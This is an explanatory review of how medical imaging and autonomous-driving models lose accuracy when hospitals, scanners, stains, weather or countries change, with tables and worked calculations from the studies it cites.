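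Across 14 labels, the AUC was on average about 4 points lower than on held-out MIMIC patients, although it was higher for four labels. Only two drops were statistically significant. The AUC for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, fell from 0.876 to 0.793, and the AUC for enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central part of the chest, fell from 0.727 to 0.519, which is close to chance. The held-out set had only 293 patients, so the test could easily miss a moderate drop. The AUC for fractures fell by 9.5 points, but this drop was not significant.

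Chandrashekar and colleagues suspect that the veterans' X-rays were better because outpatients are less ill and their clinics can control the imaging better. If so, easier images may have masked part of the performance drop caused by the shift, as cleaner labels may have done in Hanoi.

Chandrashekar and colleagues extracted the veterans' labels from radiology reports with two programs, the rule-based CheXpert and the newer CheXbert. For cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, the same network tested on the same X-rays had an AUC of 0.753 with CheXpert's labels and 0.862 with CheXbert's. This 11-point difference, due only to the labels, is larger than all but one of the 14 differences between the hospitals.

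The year of the X-ray mattered more than the patient's sex or age. For 12 of the 14 labels, the AUC fell on X-rays taken from 2020 to 2022. The training images dated from 2011 to 2016, so the model may have been out of date, or the pandemic may have changed who came in for an X-ray. Chandrashekar and colleagues proposed both explanations but tested neither. A hospital that validates a model only once, before installing it, would miss this kind of decline.

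Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, found much larger drops. They trained seven kinds of convolutional network on each of four public collections and tested every network on all four. The collections were MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert from Stanford (which shares its name with the labelling program), ChestX-ray14 from NIH and PadChest from a Spanish hospital. They used only X-rays taken from back to front, to remove one known difference between hospitals. The table shows the average AUC over six categories for DenseNet-161, which had the best in-domain score on three of the four collections.

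| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.848 | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.501 | 0.879 | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.921 | 0.723 |
| PadChest | 0.646 | 0.578 | 0.814 | 0.944 |

Several of these scores are no better than guessing, which is hard to reconcile with the veterans study, where a MIMIC-trained network reached 0.920 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The results also vary strangely between similar networks. When trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on PadChest, DenseNet-161 scored 0.490 and ResNet-101 scored 0.860. Rafferty and Rajan trained each network once, so chance may explain some of this, and differences in how the datasets' images were prepared could explain more. The table is therefore better evidence that drops vary widely than of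 how large they typically are.

A ResNet-101 trained on CheXpert scored 0.816 in-domain and 0.880 on PadChest, a dataset from a Spanish hospital. Although its score rose on PadChest, it was still 6 points below the 0.943 that the same architecture achieved there when trained on PadChest.

### Cleared haemorrhage detectors

The models so far were research systems, but hospitals can also buy software that detects intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) on CT scans. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, tested three such products on 3,902 emergency scans from a Stockholm hospital. All three had clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration and ran at the vendors' default thresholds. Of the 176 haemorrhages, one product detected 61.4%, another 63.6% and the third, made by Aidoc, 90.3%. Specificity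 was between 97% and 99%.

All three products processed the same scans, so the gap of almost 30 points must come from the software, including its training data and thresholds, rather than from differences in patients, prevalence or scanners. Järlevi and colleagues don't report the products' scores on their developers' own test data, so it is unknown whether the two weaker products dropped in Stockholm or were never much better.

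Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, tested Aidoc's software on 2,153 emergency scans in Geneva. The software had a sensitivity of 84.0% and a specificity of 94.4%, compared with 96.4% and 99.6% for the hospital's radiology residents. Pedrini and colleagues list five earlier tests of the same software, with sensitivities from 68.2% to 92.3%.

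Differences between patients could produce much of that range. In Geneva, the software found 95.2% of haemorrhages with bleeding at multiple sites but only 69.2% of those at a single site, which made up 43% of cases. If single-site bleeds made up 70% of cases, overall sensitivity would fall from 84% to 77% with the same scanner and software. Pedrini and colleagues also note that hospitals with other makes of scanner report similar misses, such as small or faint bleeds. They take this as a sign that the misses come more from the software than from the equipment.

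Lower prevalence also reduces precision, which medical authors often call positive predictive value. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* lists two tests of another product, Rapid ICH. Precision was 95.6% in a multicentre study where 158 of 308 scans showed a haemorrhage, and 44.7% at a single hospital where 37 of 307 scans did.

The lower prevalence of haemorrhage explains only part of this fall in precision. The model also performed worse at the single hospital: sensitivity was 91.9%, compared with 95.6% in the multicentre study, and specificity was 84.4%, compared with 95.3%. If both had stayed at the multicentre level, the lower prevalence alone would have reduced precision to about 74%. The remaining 29 points of the fall come from the worse sensitivity and, mostly, the worse specificity.

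### What the published record leaves out

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a meta-analysis of 51 studies, reports a pooled sensitivity of 94.5%, about 30 points above the two weaker products in Stockholm. Selective publication may account for part of that gap. A team whose model fails at a second hospital may leave the result out or never submit the paper, which makes published drops look rarer and smaller than they are. Even published failures can be impossible to trace to a product. The vendors of the two weaker Stockholm products asked for anonymity, citing commercial confidentiality, so buyers can't tell which products they were.

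External testing is also rare. AuntMinnie's *Most radiology AI studies lack proper validation* describes a Korean review in which only 6% of studies reported it. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review of papers from 2015 to 2019, found that 77 of 535 articles externally validated their results in a comparable way. This leaves little evidence, and it can also bias the evidence towards failure, because getting scans from another hospital takes effort and researchers may be more willing to make that effort when they suspect a problem.

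The 81% that Yu and colleagues found can't be used as the probability that a particular model will do worse at a particular hospital, because nobody knows how much it was shifted by which models researchers chose to test and which results developers withheld. In an invented example, 50 out of 100 models would do worse at a new hospital. Researchers test 20, mostly ones they distrust, and 15 of those do worse, so the share is 75% instead of 50%. If the developers then withhold five of those 15 results, the published share falls to 10 out of 15, or 67%. With other numbers, it could also end up below 50%.

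## Medical imaging: drops caused by scanners, stains and software

Two hospitals rarely differ only in their machines, so the drops in the previous section don't isolate the effect of the equipment. The cleanest test is to image the same patient, or the same slide, on two devices and run the model on both images. The anatomy and the correct label are then identical, so any change in the output comes from the device. Laboratories can easily make such pairs from glass slides, which they can scan repeatedly. Pairs are rarer in X-ray and CT, where a second image means a second dose of radiation, and most studies compare different patients on different machines.

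### How the device changes the image

An MRI scanner uses radio pulses to tip the protons in the body's hydrogen atoms out of alignment with a magnetic field, then records the signal they give off. The repetition time, $TR$, is the interval between pulses, and the echo time, $TE$, is the delay between a pulse and the recording. In a basic spin-echo scan, the brightness of a tissue is roughly

$$S \propto \rho\,(1 - e^{-TR/T_1})\,e^{-TE/T_2},$$

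where $\rho$ is the tissue's density of protons and $T_1$ and $T_2$ are time constants that differ between tissues. Take two tissues with the same $\rho$. One has a $T_1$ of 600 milliseconds and a $T_2$ of 80, roughly like the brain's white matter, and the other has 4,000 and 2,000, roughly like the fluid around the brain. With a $TR$ of 500 and a $TE$ of 15, the first tissue is four times as bright as the second. With a $TR$ of 4,000 and a $TE$ of 100, the second is twice as bright as the first.

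Radiologists treat those two settings as different types of scan. Settings vary much less between hospitals running the same type, but these smaller differences also change the contrast between tissues. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, note that $TR$, $TE$ and the flip angle (how far the pulse tips the protons) were distributed differently on the GE and Siemens scanners in one breast MRI dataset.

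A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles, and a computer reconstructs how strongly each point absorbs them, $\mu$. It reports the result in Hounsfield units:

$$HU = 1000 \times \frac{\mu - \mu_{\text{water}}}{\mu_{\text{water}}}.$$

On any calibrated CT scanner, water has a value of 0 and air about −1,000, so CT values have a fixed meaning that MRI brightness lacks. The image still depends on the reconstruction settings. A sharp filter keeps fine edges along with the noise, and a smooth one suppresses both. Thicker slices average more tissue together. If a nodule 2 mm thick has a value of 0 and the lung around it −850, the value there is 0 in a 1 mm slice through the nodule but −510 in a 5 mm slice that contains all of it.

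In a plain X-ray or a mammogram, the beam crosses the body once and reaches the detector with intensity $I = I_0\,e^{-\int \mu(E)\,dx}$, where $I_0$ is its initial intensity and $\mu(E)$ is how strongly the tissue absorbs it at energy $E$. Because absorption depends on energy, a different beam changes the contrast between tissues. The machine then processes the image for human viewing. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland et al., 2026) lists noise reduction, edge enhancement and contrast adjustment among the usual steps. AI companies build their products for these processed images because clinics rarely keep the unprocessed ones for long. A software update can therefore change a model's input even when the X-ray tube and detector stay the same.

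A tissue section is nearly colourless until a laboratory stains it. Haematoxylin turns the cell nuclei blue-purple and eosin turns most of the rest pink. If $h$ and $e$ are the amounts of the two dyes at a point, the light that gets through in colour channel $c$ is about

$$I_c = I_{0,c}\,e^{-(a_c h + b_c e)}.$$

In the laboratory, a longer staining bath or a thicker section raises $h$ and $e$, and a different dye formula changes the absorption constants $a_c$ and $b_c$. The slide scanner's lamp sets $I_{0,c}$, and its sensor and colour correction determine which pixel value each $I_c$ becomes. Stain colour augmentation imitates the laboratory changes by varying the dyes at random.

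### Scanner makers in MRI, X-ray and CT

Guo and colleagues compared the effect of the scanner across types of imaging. They split each of seven public datasets by scanner manufacturer, trained a separate network on each half, and tested each network on new patients from both. They repeated every experiment ten times with different random seeds. The table gives the average drop, in AUC points, when a network moved from manufacturer A to manufacturer B and from B to A. Negative numbers mean that AUC rose.

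| Dataset | Task | Makers A and B | Drop, A to B | Drop, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney CT | Find slices with a tumour | Siemens, others | Not reported | 5.6 |
| Lung CT | Separate nodules of high and low malignancy | GE, others | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Head and neck CT | Find slices with a tumour | GE, others | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Throat cancer CT | Detect papillomavirus status | GE, Toshiba | −0.2 | −1.3 |
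| Prostate MRI | Find slices with a tumour | Siemens, others | 28.6 | 3.5 |
| Breast MRI | Identify cancers above stage 2 | GE, Siemens | 7.2 | −0.5 |
| Chest X-ray | Detect an enlarged heart | Two anonymous makers | 1.8 | 11.6 |

The average drop was 9.7 points for MRI, 6.7 for X-ray and about 2 for CT. Guo and colleagues suggest that CT had the smallest drop because its settings are much more standardized, while MRI has many settings that directly affect tissue contrast. This explanation fits the physics, but the ranking is based on little data. There was only one X-ray dataset, and the two MRI datasets gave very different results.

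In prostate MRI, the network trained on Siemens scans scored 0.505 on other makers' scans, about the level of guessing, while a network trained on those makers' scans scored 0.692. The second network scored 0.657 on Siemens scans, 13 points below the Siemens-trained network. Its own score fell only slightly between the two test sets because the Siemens set was easier. Averaging the two directions cancels this difference in difficulty and gives a drop of 16 points for prostate MRI. The drop for breast MRI is 3.4 points, slightly less than the 4.0 for lung CT, so the prostate dataset accounts for most of MRI's bad result.

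The prostate scans came from three Dutch centres, so a change of scanner maker may often have meant a change of centre too, while the breast scans came from a single institution. In every dataset, the two makers' scanners imaged different patients, although the labelling scheme was the same. Many of the smaller drops are also uncertain. For example, the breast MRI network's 7.2-point drop is the difference between two AUCs with standard deviations of 0.085 and 0.138 across the ten runs.

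Guo and colleagues had already rescaled all the images with z-scores, subtracting the mean brightness and dividing by the standard deviation. This removes overall changes in brightness or contrast, so the remaining drops must have other causes. Rescaling can't correct a change in how bright one tissue is relative to another. Adding random noise to the training images didn't help on other scanners, which is unsurprising because noise doesn't imitate such a change.

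### A second retinal scanner

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses reflected near-infrared light to build a three-dimensional image of the retina. In *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) developed a system that uses OCT scans to recommend how urgently patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London should be referred. One network labels each part of the scan as one of 15 classes of tissue, disease or image artefact. A second network uses the resulting map to make one of four recommendations, from urgent referral to observation only.

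The system gave the wrong recommendation for 5.5% of 997 patients scanned on the Topcon machines used for training. It was wrong for 46.6% of 116 other patients scanned on a Heidelberg Spectralis machine. The system's first network mislabeled structures in the Spectralis images as additional layers of the retina.

De Fauw and colleagues then had people outline the tissues in 152 more Spectralis scans and retrained the first network on scans from both machines, without changing the second network. The error rate on the same 116 patients fell to 3.4%.

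The rise in errors from 5.5% to 46.6% doesn't isolate the scanner's effect, because the patients changed too. The fall to 3.4% is better evidence of that effect, since the scans and correct answers stayed the same and retraining changed only the network that handles the scanner's raw images. The cases weren't unusually hard either, since five retina specialists, who also had the clinical notes, had error rates of 1.7% to 3.4% on them. The retrained system made four errors among 116 patients, so its true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

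De Fauw and colleagues chose the Spectralis partly because its scans look so different from Topcon's, so the 46.6% error rate comes from a deliberately hard test. The original system was wrong on 16.4% of 61 scans from a Zeiss machine. Retraining with six outlined Zeiss scans reduced this to 9.8%, which is only four fewer errors.

The repair needed little new labelled data because the system splits the task between two networks. The second network was trained on 14,884 scans with a confirmed referral decision, and adapting the system to the Spectralis required no more of those. A single network trained directly from scan to referral was just as accurate on the Topcon machines, but it has no separate part that could be retrained on outlined tissue alone.

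### Mammography machines and their software

Breast-screening software gives each mammogram a score and would recall women for more tests if their score passes an operating threshold. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial product, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from six Swiss screening sites. Its maker, iCAD, says most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but some of the Swiss sites used Philips machines.

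| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all women | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Sensitivity at a shared threshold of 23 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Specificity at a shared threshold of 23 | 76.9% | 77.6% | 95.4% |
| Best threshold for the device | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Sensitivity at that threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Specificity at that threshold | 87.6% | 83.1% | 92.0% |

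Scores were lower on the Philips machine for women with and without cancer, so a shared threshold missed a third of the cancers there. Blum and colleagues conclude that the software did poorly on the Philips machine even with its own threshold, but this is less certain. The sensitivity of 77.1% is based on only 35 cancers, of which the software detected 27, and the 95% interval runs from 60% to 90%. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% for Philips, compared with 87.7% for Siemens and 86.8% for GE. Blum and colleagues also chose the device-specific thresholds on the same mammograms they used for testing, so the results at those thresholds are probably somewhat too good.

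The women and the sites also differed between machines, but one programme screened all the women and used the same cancer registry for follow-up. The Philips scores were still about 10 points lower after Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density and other differences between the women. Radiologists found 94.3% of the cancers on Philips images, so those cancers weren't especially hard for people to find.

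*Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* reports a similar pattern with another product. The AUC was 0.93 on one maker's machines and 0.92 on another's, but sensitivity at the same threshold was 90.1% on the first and 81.8% on the second. By contrast, in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, the AI's sensitivity stayed between 76.9% and 79.9% on Hologic, GE and Siemens machines in the UK, and its specificity varied by less than a percentage point.

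Two scanner models from one maker can differ more than that. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's system on 115,973 women from five British screening services. Its performance was similar across the same three makers, but it recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia, and 10.9% of those imaged on the newer Selenia Dimensions. The two groups contained different women, so this comparison doesn't isolate the machine's effect either.

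Kelly and colleagues later ran the system at 12 London sites without letting it influence anyone's care. Its AUC was still 0.98, but the threshold they had set on images from around 2016 was now too low. The system recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers reset the threshold, the system recalled 6.7% and 10%. They attribute the shift to new machines, changes in how the human readers worked and a different mix of cases, but can't separate their effects.

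A screening service in north-east Scotland provides better evidence about software, because its machines stayed where they were. Four of its Selenia Dimensions machines received the same software upgrade on different dates, while the AI and its threshold stayed the same. The AI would have recalled between 8% and 13% of women each month before the upgrade, and between 24% and 39% afterwards. The jump on each machine coincided with its upgrade.

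The women differed from month to month, but it's hard to see why they would have changed abruptly on four separate dates. The first human reader's recall rate stayed about the same. According to Mackenzie and colleagues, the upgrade changed image sharpness by an amount barely visible to the eye. Radiologists looking over the new images would therefore be unlikely to notice a problem for the AI.

*Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) reports that pressing the breast harder slightly lowered radiologists' specificity but had no detectable effect on the AI's.

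The vendor's standard threshold didn't suit the Scottish machines even before the upgrade. Across the whole period, it would have led to 48% of women being recalled, although the AUC was 0.95. Using separate thresholds for the two software versions cut the recall rate to 13% and still caught 91% of the cancers found at screening.

Scanner settings vary a great deal between clinics. Mackenzie and colleagues collected data on 498 mammography machines in the UK between January 2023 and February 2024. They found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of the workstation software. Five screening units had Fujifilm machines, and all five processed their images differently. The radiation dose on Siemens machines ranged from 80% to 150% of the maker's standard.

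Image file headers record the software version and many of the processing settings, although each manufacturer stores the settings in a different place. A hospital can therefore ask a vendor which software versions the model was tested on, and compare the answer with its own files before running the model.

### Rejected photographs in Thai eye clinics

Some models reject images below a quality limit. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used a Google model. The model screens photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes.

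The model rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article about the study by Beede and colleagues. Google had trained it on high-quality images and, to keep its answers accurate, set it to reject images below a certain quality. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The clinics told patients whose photographs were rejected to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which was difficult for people without a car or time off work. Some nurses also spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted.

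An accuracy figure based only on accepted photographs leaves out this loss. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with the disease, the model rejects the photographs of 20 and detects the disease in 76 of the other 80. Its reported sensitivity is 95%, but it has found only 76 of the 100 patients. The 20 whose photographs were rejected can be diagnosed only if they make the second trip.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study of 7,651 patients in Thailand, reports 94.7% accuracy for vision-threatening disease. It also reports that 31.5% of patients were referred, which includes those with signs of disease, ungradable photographs or poor eyesight. A clinic also needs this referral rate to plan its specialist appointments.

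The Thai study doesn't show how much lighting contributed to the rejection rate. The rooms, photographers and patients all differed from those behind the training images, and nobody photographed the same patients again in better conditions. Diagnostic labels did not affect the rejection rate, because the model rejected the photographs before making a diagnosis. Poor lighting is still a plausible cause, and a clinic can fix it without changing the model.

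### Medical-centre signals in pathology models

Pathology foundation models are large networks pretrained on many slides. They convert each small tile of a slide into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A developer can then train a much smaller classifier on the embeddings to make a particular diagnosis. *HERO* (2026) warns that if the embeddings contain information about the centre, scanner or stain, every model built on them inherits it.

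*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten such models and found that their robustness to differences between medical centres varied widely. PathoROB, a benchmark for the same problem, covers 28 types of tissue and cancer from 34 centres. Its main measure, the robustness index, compares how strongly biology and medical centre determine which embeddings lie close together (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, 2026). For example, biology dominates if the nearest neighbours of a tumour tile from hospital A are tumour tiles from other hospitals, while the centre dominates if they are healthy tiles from hospital A.

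PathoROB's developers tested 20 foundation models. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) summarizes the result as persistent sensitivity to non-biological differences. The index doesn't isolate the scanner's effect, because centres also differ in their surgery, laboratory protocols, stains and patients.

The index also does not directly measure lost diagnostic accuracy. The chest X-ray experiments by Zech and colleagues suggest that a classifier is unlikely to use information about the centre unless the centre predicts the disease in its training data.

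*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* describes a paired study that shows the effect of the scanner alone more clearly. Researchers scanned the same slides on different devices, so the patients, stain and correct labels didn't change. AUC was largely stable, but calibration, the match between a model's scores and the actual probability of disease, shifted with the scanner. A threshold chosen on one scanner may therefore give a different sensitivity on another, as happened in mammography. Larger models and models with more pretraining weren't reliably more robust.

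Rescanning a slide doesn't change its stain, so the stable AUC doesn't show that the model would perform as well on slides from a new laboratory. The much larger drop on Camelyon17 came from a change of hospital, with new patients and new staining, and from a smaller network without this kind of pretraining.

According to *HERO*, current robustness tests evaluate predictions on single tiles, and the field still lacks tests of whole-slide predictions across institutions. A patient's result usually combines predictions from many tiles, which tends to cancel out random errors. But an unfamiliar stain affects every tile on the slide, and the resulting errors may all skew the result in the same direction.

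## Autonomous driving: drops with weather, light, city and sensor

A road test in new weather also changes the scene, because the pedestrians and parked cars are different by the time fog arrives. If the new images come from a different dataset, the city and the camera usually change too. In pathology, researchers can compare two scanners without changing the subject by scanning the same glass slide on both.

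### Real fog, night, rain and snow

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) came closer than most to photographing the same scene in different conditions. For *ACDC*, they drove around Switzerland with a GoPro camera in fog, at night, in rain and in snow, then drove the same routes again in clear daylight. They picked 4,006 of the adverse images, about 1,000 per condition, and professional annotators assigned the pixels to 19 classes such as road, person and car. Where an image was too dark or snowy to make out, the annotators looked at the clear image of the same spot.

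ACDC has the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, a standard dataset of street scenes from mostly German cities, taken by day in clear weather, so a network trained on Cityscapes can run on ACDC unchanged. HRNet, a leading segmentation network at the time, scored a mean IoU of 80.4% on Cityscapes. The table gives its scores on ACDC after training on each dataset.

| ACDC test images | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on ACDC | Difference |
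|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 38.4 | 74.7 | 36.3 |
| Night | 20.6 | 65.3 | 44.7 |
| Rain | 44.8 | 77.7 | 32.9 |
| Snow | 35.1 | 76.3 | 41.2 |
| All four | 35.3 | 75.0 | 39.7 |

A network trained on Cityscapes scored 45.1 points lower on ACDC than on Cityscapes. A network trained on ACDC reached 75.0% on ACDC, so 39.7 of those points come from the shift and only 5.4 from harder images. The Cityscapes network scored 24 points lower at night than in rain. The ACDC network also scored 12 points lower at night, so about half of that gap remains even with training on night images.

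The 39.7-point drop may not be due to bad weather alone, because ACDC also has a different camera and different streets. Labels for ACDC's clear-weather images would have made it possible to measure these effects separately, but the 2021 release has none. Another experiment by Sakaridis and colleagues hints at their size. They trained DeepLabv3+ on one ACDC condition at a time, using about 400 images each, and tested it on all four.

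| Trained on | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| ACDC fog | 68.7 | 40.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| ACDC night | 58.5 | 59.2 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| ACDC rain | 65.2 | 46.0 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| ACDC snow | 59.2 | 38.0 | 69.3 | 70.5 |

At night, the network trained on daytime fog scored 40.7% and the Cityscapes network scored 25.0%. Fog and darkness have little in common apart from poor contrast, so much of that gain probably comes from familiarity with the camera and the Swiss streets. In rain, at night and in snow, training on fog closed 46% to 60% of the gap between the Cityscapes network and one trained on the condition being tested. If familiarity with the camera and streets explains most of this, weather and light account for only about half of the shift.

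The table gives little evidence that what a network learns at night generalizes better. Sakaridis and colleagues infer that it does because the night-trained network does much better in the other conditions than the other networks do at night. However, night images are harder for every network. Compared with the network trained on the test condition, the night-trained network scores 16 points lower on average in the other conditions, and the other three score 18 points lower at night.

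ACDC is a deliberately severe test because its fog, rain and snow images come only from stretches of video where those conditions were intense. Performance should drop less in light rain.

A mean over 19 classes can also hide low scores on the classes that matter most for safety. Even when DeepLabv3+ networks were trained on the same condition they were tested on, IoU for people was 53.5% in fog and 78.2% in snow. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that this is because distant people are both small and low in contrast in fog. Scores for road and pavement were lowest in snow, because the two look alike when covered.

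### Choosing and repairing a network

A network chosen for its Cityscapes score could do badly in Swiss weather. Sakaridis and colleagues trained four networks once on Cityscapes and once on ACDC, then tested both versions on ACDC. HRNet scored highest of the four when trained on ACDC but lowest when trained on Cityscapes. The older RefineNet came third when trained on ACDC, at 65.3%, but first when trained on Cityscapes, at 43.7%.

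Sakaridis and colleagues suspected that HRNet had enough capacity to overfit to Cityscapes, so they trained it on Cityscapes and ACDC together. It scored 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC, about as well as two networks trained separately on each dataset. With labelled images of bad weather, the network could therefore learn to handle bad weather without becoming noticeably less accurate in good weather.

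Each ACDC image took 3.3 hours to annotate and check, so developers would like to manage with unlabelled images from the new conditions. Sakaridis and colleagues tried eight methods for doing so, all built on the older DeepLabv2 network, which scored 38.0% on ACDC without adaptation. Most of the methods lowered that score. The best, FDA, raised it to 45.7%. Ordinary training reached 47.1% with 100 labelled ACDC images, which represent about 330 hours of work, and 55.3% with all 1,600.

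### Simulated weather

Simulation is cheaper, and it keeps the scene fixed. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied 15 artificial corruptions to the Cityscapes validation images, each at five strengths. The corruptions include snow and fog but also noise, blur and compression-like digital effects. If $P_{c,s}$ is the score under corruption $c$ at strength $s$, the benchmark's main measure is the plain average

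$$\text{mPC} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} P_{c,s}.$$

A Faster R-CNN object detector trained on clean Cityscapes images had an average precision (AP) of 36.4 on clean test images and 12.2 on corrupted ones, a loss of two-thirds. AP here is averaged over IoU thresholds from 50% to 95%.

Real weather gave a very different result. Michaelis and colleagues also trained the detector on clear-weather images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos, and tested it on BDD100K images taken in other weather. In a separate experiment, they trained on daytime images and tested on nighttime ones.

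| Test | Familiar condition | New condition | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 simulated corruptions, Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 24.2 |
| Real rain, BDD100K | 27.8 | 27.6 | 0.2 |
| Real snow, BDD100K | 27.8 | 23.6 | 4.2 |
| Real night, BDD100K | 30.0 | 21.5 | 8.5 |

The simulated figure averages over arbitrary strengths of mostly unrelated effects, so it does not predict the drop in rain. The real figures may understate that drop. Michaelis and colleagues note that many BDD100K images labelled "rainy" show only a wet road. The drop depends on how hard it rains, and neither 24.2 nor 0.2 measures it for a downpour.

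Michaelis and colleagues present their benchmark as a useful approximation of natural conditions. When they added copies of the training images in the style of paintings, scores improved both in the simulated conditions and in real rain, in real snow and at night. This supports using the benchmark to compare training methods, but not using it to convert a simulated drop into a real one.

Fog shows where a simulation can go wrong, because its basic physics is simple. Michaelis and colleagues used Foggy Cityscapes, which adds artificial fog to the original images. For an object at distance $d$ whose brightness in clear air is $J$, the usual model of the brightness that reaches the camera is

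$$I = J\,e^{-\beta d} + L\,(1 - e^{-\beta d}),$$

where $L$ is the brightness of the fog and $\beta$ its density. With $\beta = 0.02$ per metre, an object 50 m away keeps 37% of its contrast and one 100 m away keeps 14%. The detector's AP fell from 36.4 in clear air to 30.2 at $\beta = 0.005$, 25.1 at 0.01 and 18.7 at 0.02.

The formula assumes that the fog is uniform and evenly lit, and it requires the correct distance to every pixel. Real fog drifts in patches and scatters the light of headlamps, droplets settle on the windscreen, and the camera may lengthen its exposure. Simulated snow differs even more from the real thing, since flakes drawn over a summer street leave the road markings visible and the traffic moving as usual. In ACDC, models confuse road with pavement because of snow lying on the ground.

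The amount an image changes also doesn't reliably predict how much performance drops. Michaelis and colleagues found that corruptions that altered pixel values more tended, if anything, to harm detection slightly less. Fog changes nearly every pixel but leaves local shapes intact, while impulse noise ruins detection by changing a few pixels.

On ACDC's images of real fog, SFSU, a network trained on the simulated fog of Foggy Cityscapes, scored 45.6%, slightly below the 46.4% of a RefineNet trained on ordinary Cityscapes. CMAda, which learned from both simulated fog and real fog around Zurich, scored 51.2%. But DMAda, a network adapted to night driving, scored 50.7% on the same images, so CMAda's advantage may have little to do with fog and more to do with learning from real images of difficult driving conditions.

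### How far the older scores still apply

Developers have largely replaced HRNet, Faster R-CNN and other networks of their generation with models pretrained on far bigger image collections. The 45-point drop on ACDC dates from 2021 and is a poor basis for predicting how much a current model would lose.

In an older test relevant to what better pretraining might do, Michaelis and colleagues ran several detectors on everyday photographs from the COCO dataset with the same 15 corruptions applied.

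| Detector | Clean AP | Corrupted AP | Drop | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 (64x4d) | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 57% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade, ResNeXt-101 (64x4d) | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 65% |

The second name in each row is the backbone, the part of the network that turns the image into features. Scores on corrupted images rose by 14.5 points from the first detector to the last, but the drop stayed at about 18 points. These results don't show whether the pattern continues with today's pretraining, especially as the last detector also had additional training data.

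### Cars of a different size

Driving systems have to locate other cars in three dimensions, and many use lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained PointRCNN, a lidar detector, on each of five driving datasets and tested each version on all five. The German dataset, KITTI, has 3,712 training scenes from around Karlsruhe, all recorded in the daytime in clear weather. They took another 12,000 training scenes from Waymo's dataset, which was recorded in Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco.

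A detection counted as correct if the IoU between the predicted and true 3D boxes was above 0.7. For unobstructed cars within 30 m, the detector trained on KITTI had an average precision of 82.5 on KITTI and 11.9 on Waymo. A detector trained on Waymo scored 85.3 on Waymo, so the American scenes weren't harder, and the whole 70.6-point drop comes from the shift.

A score of 11.9 sounds as if the detector was nearly blind in America. It wasn't. Suppose a car is 4.8 m long, 2.0 m wide and 1.8 m high, and the detector places a box of 4.4 by 1.8 by 1.5 m entirely inside it. Seen from above, the IoU is

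$$\frac{4.4 \times 1.8}{4.8 \times 2.0} = 0.83,$$

and the car counts as found. In three dimensions it is

$$\frac{4.4 \times 1.8 \times 1.5}{4.8 \times 2.0 \times 1.8} = 0.69,$$

and the same box counts as a miss. The KITTI detector's precision on Waymo was indeed much better from above, at 45.2.

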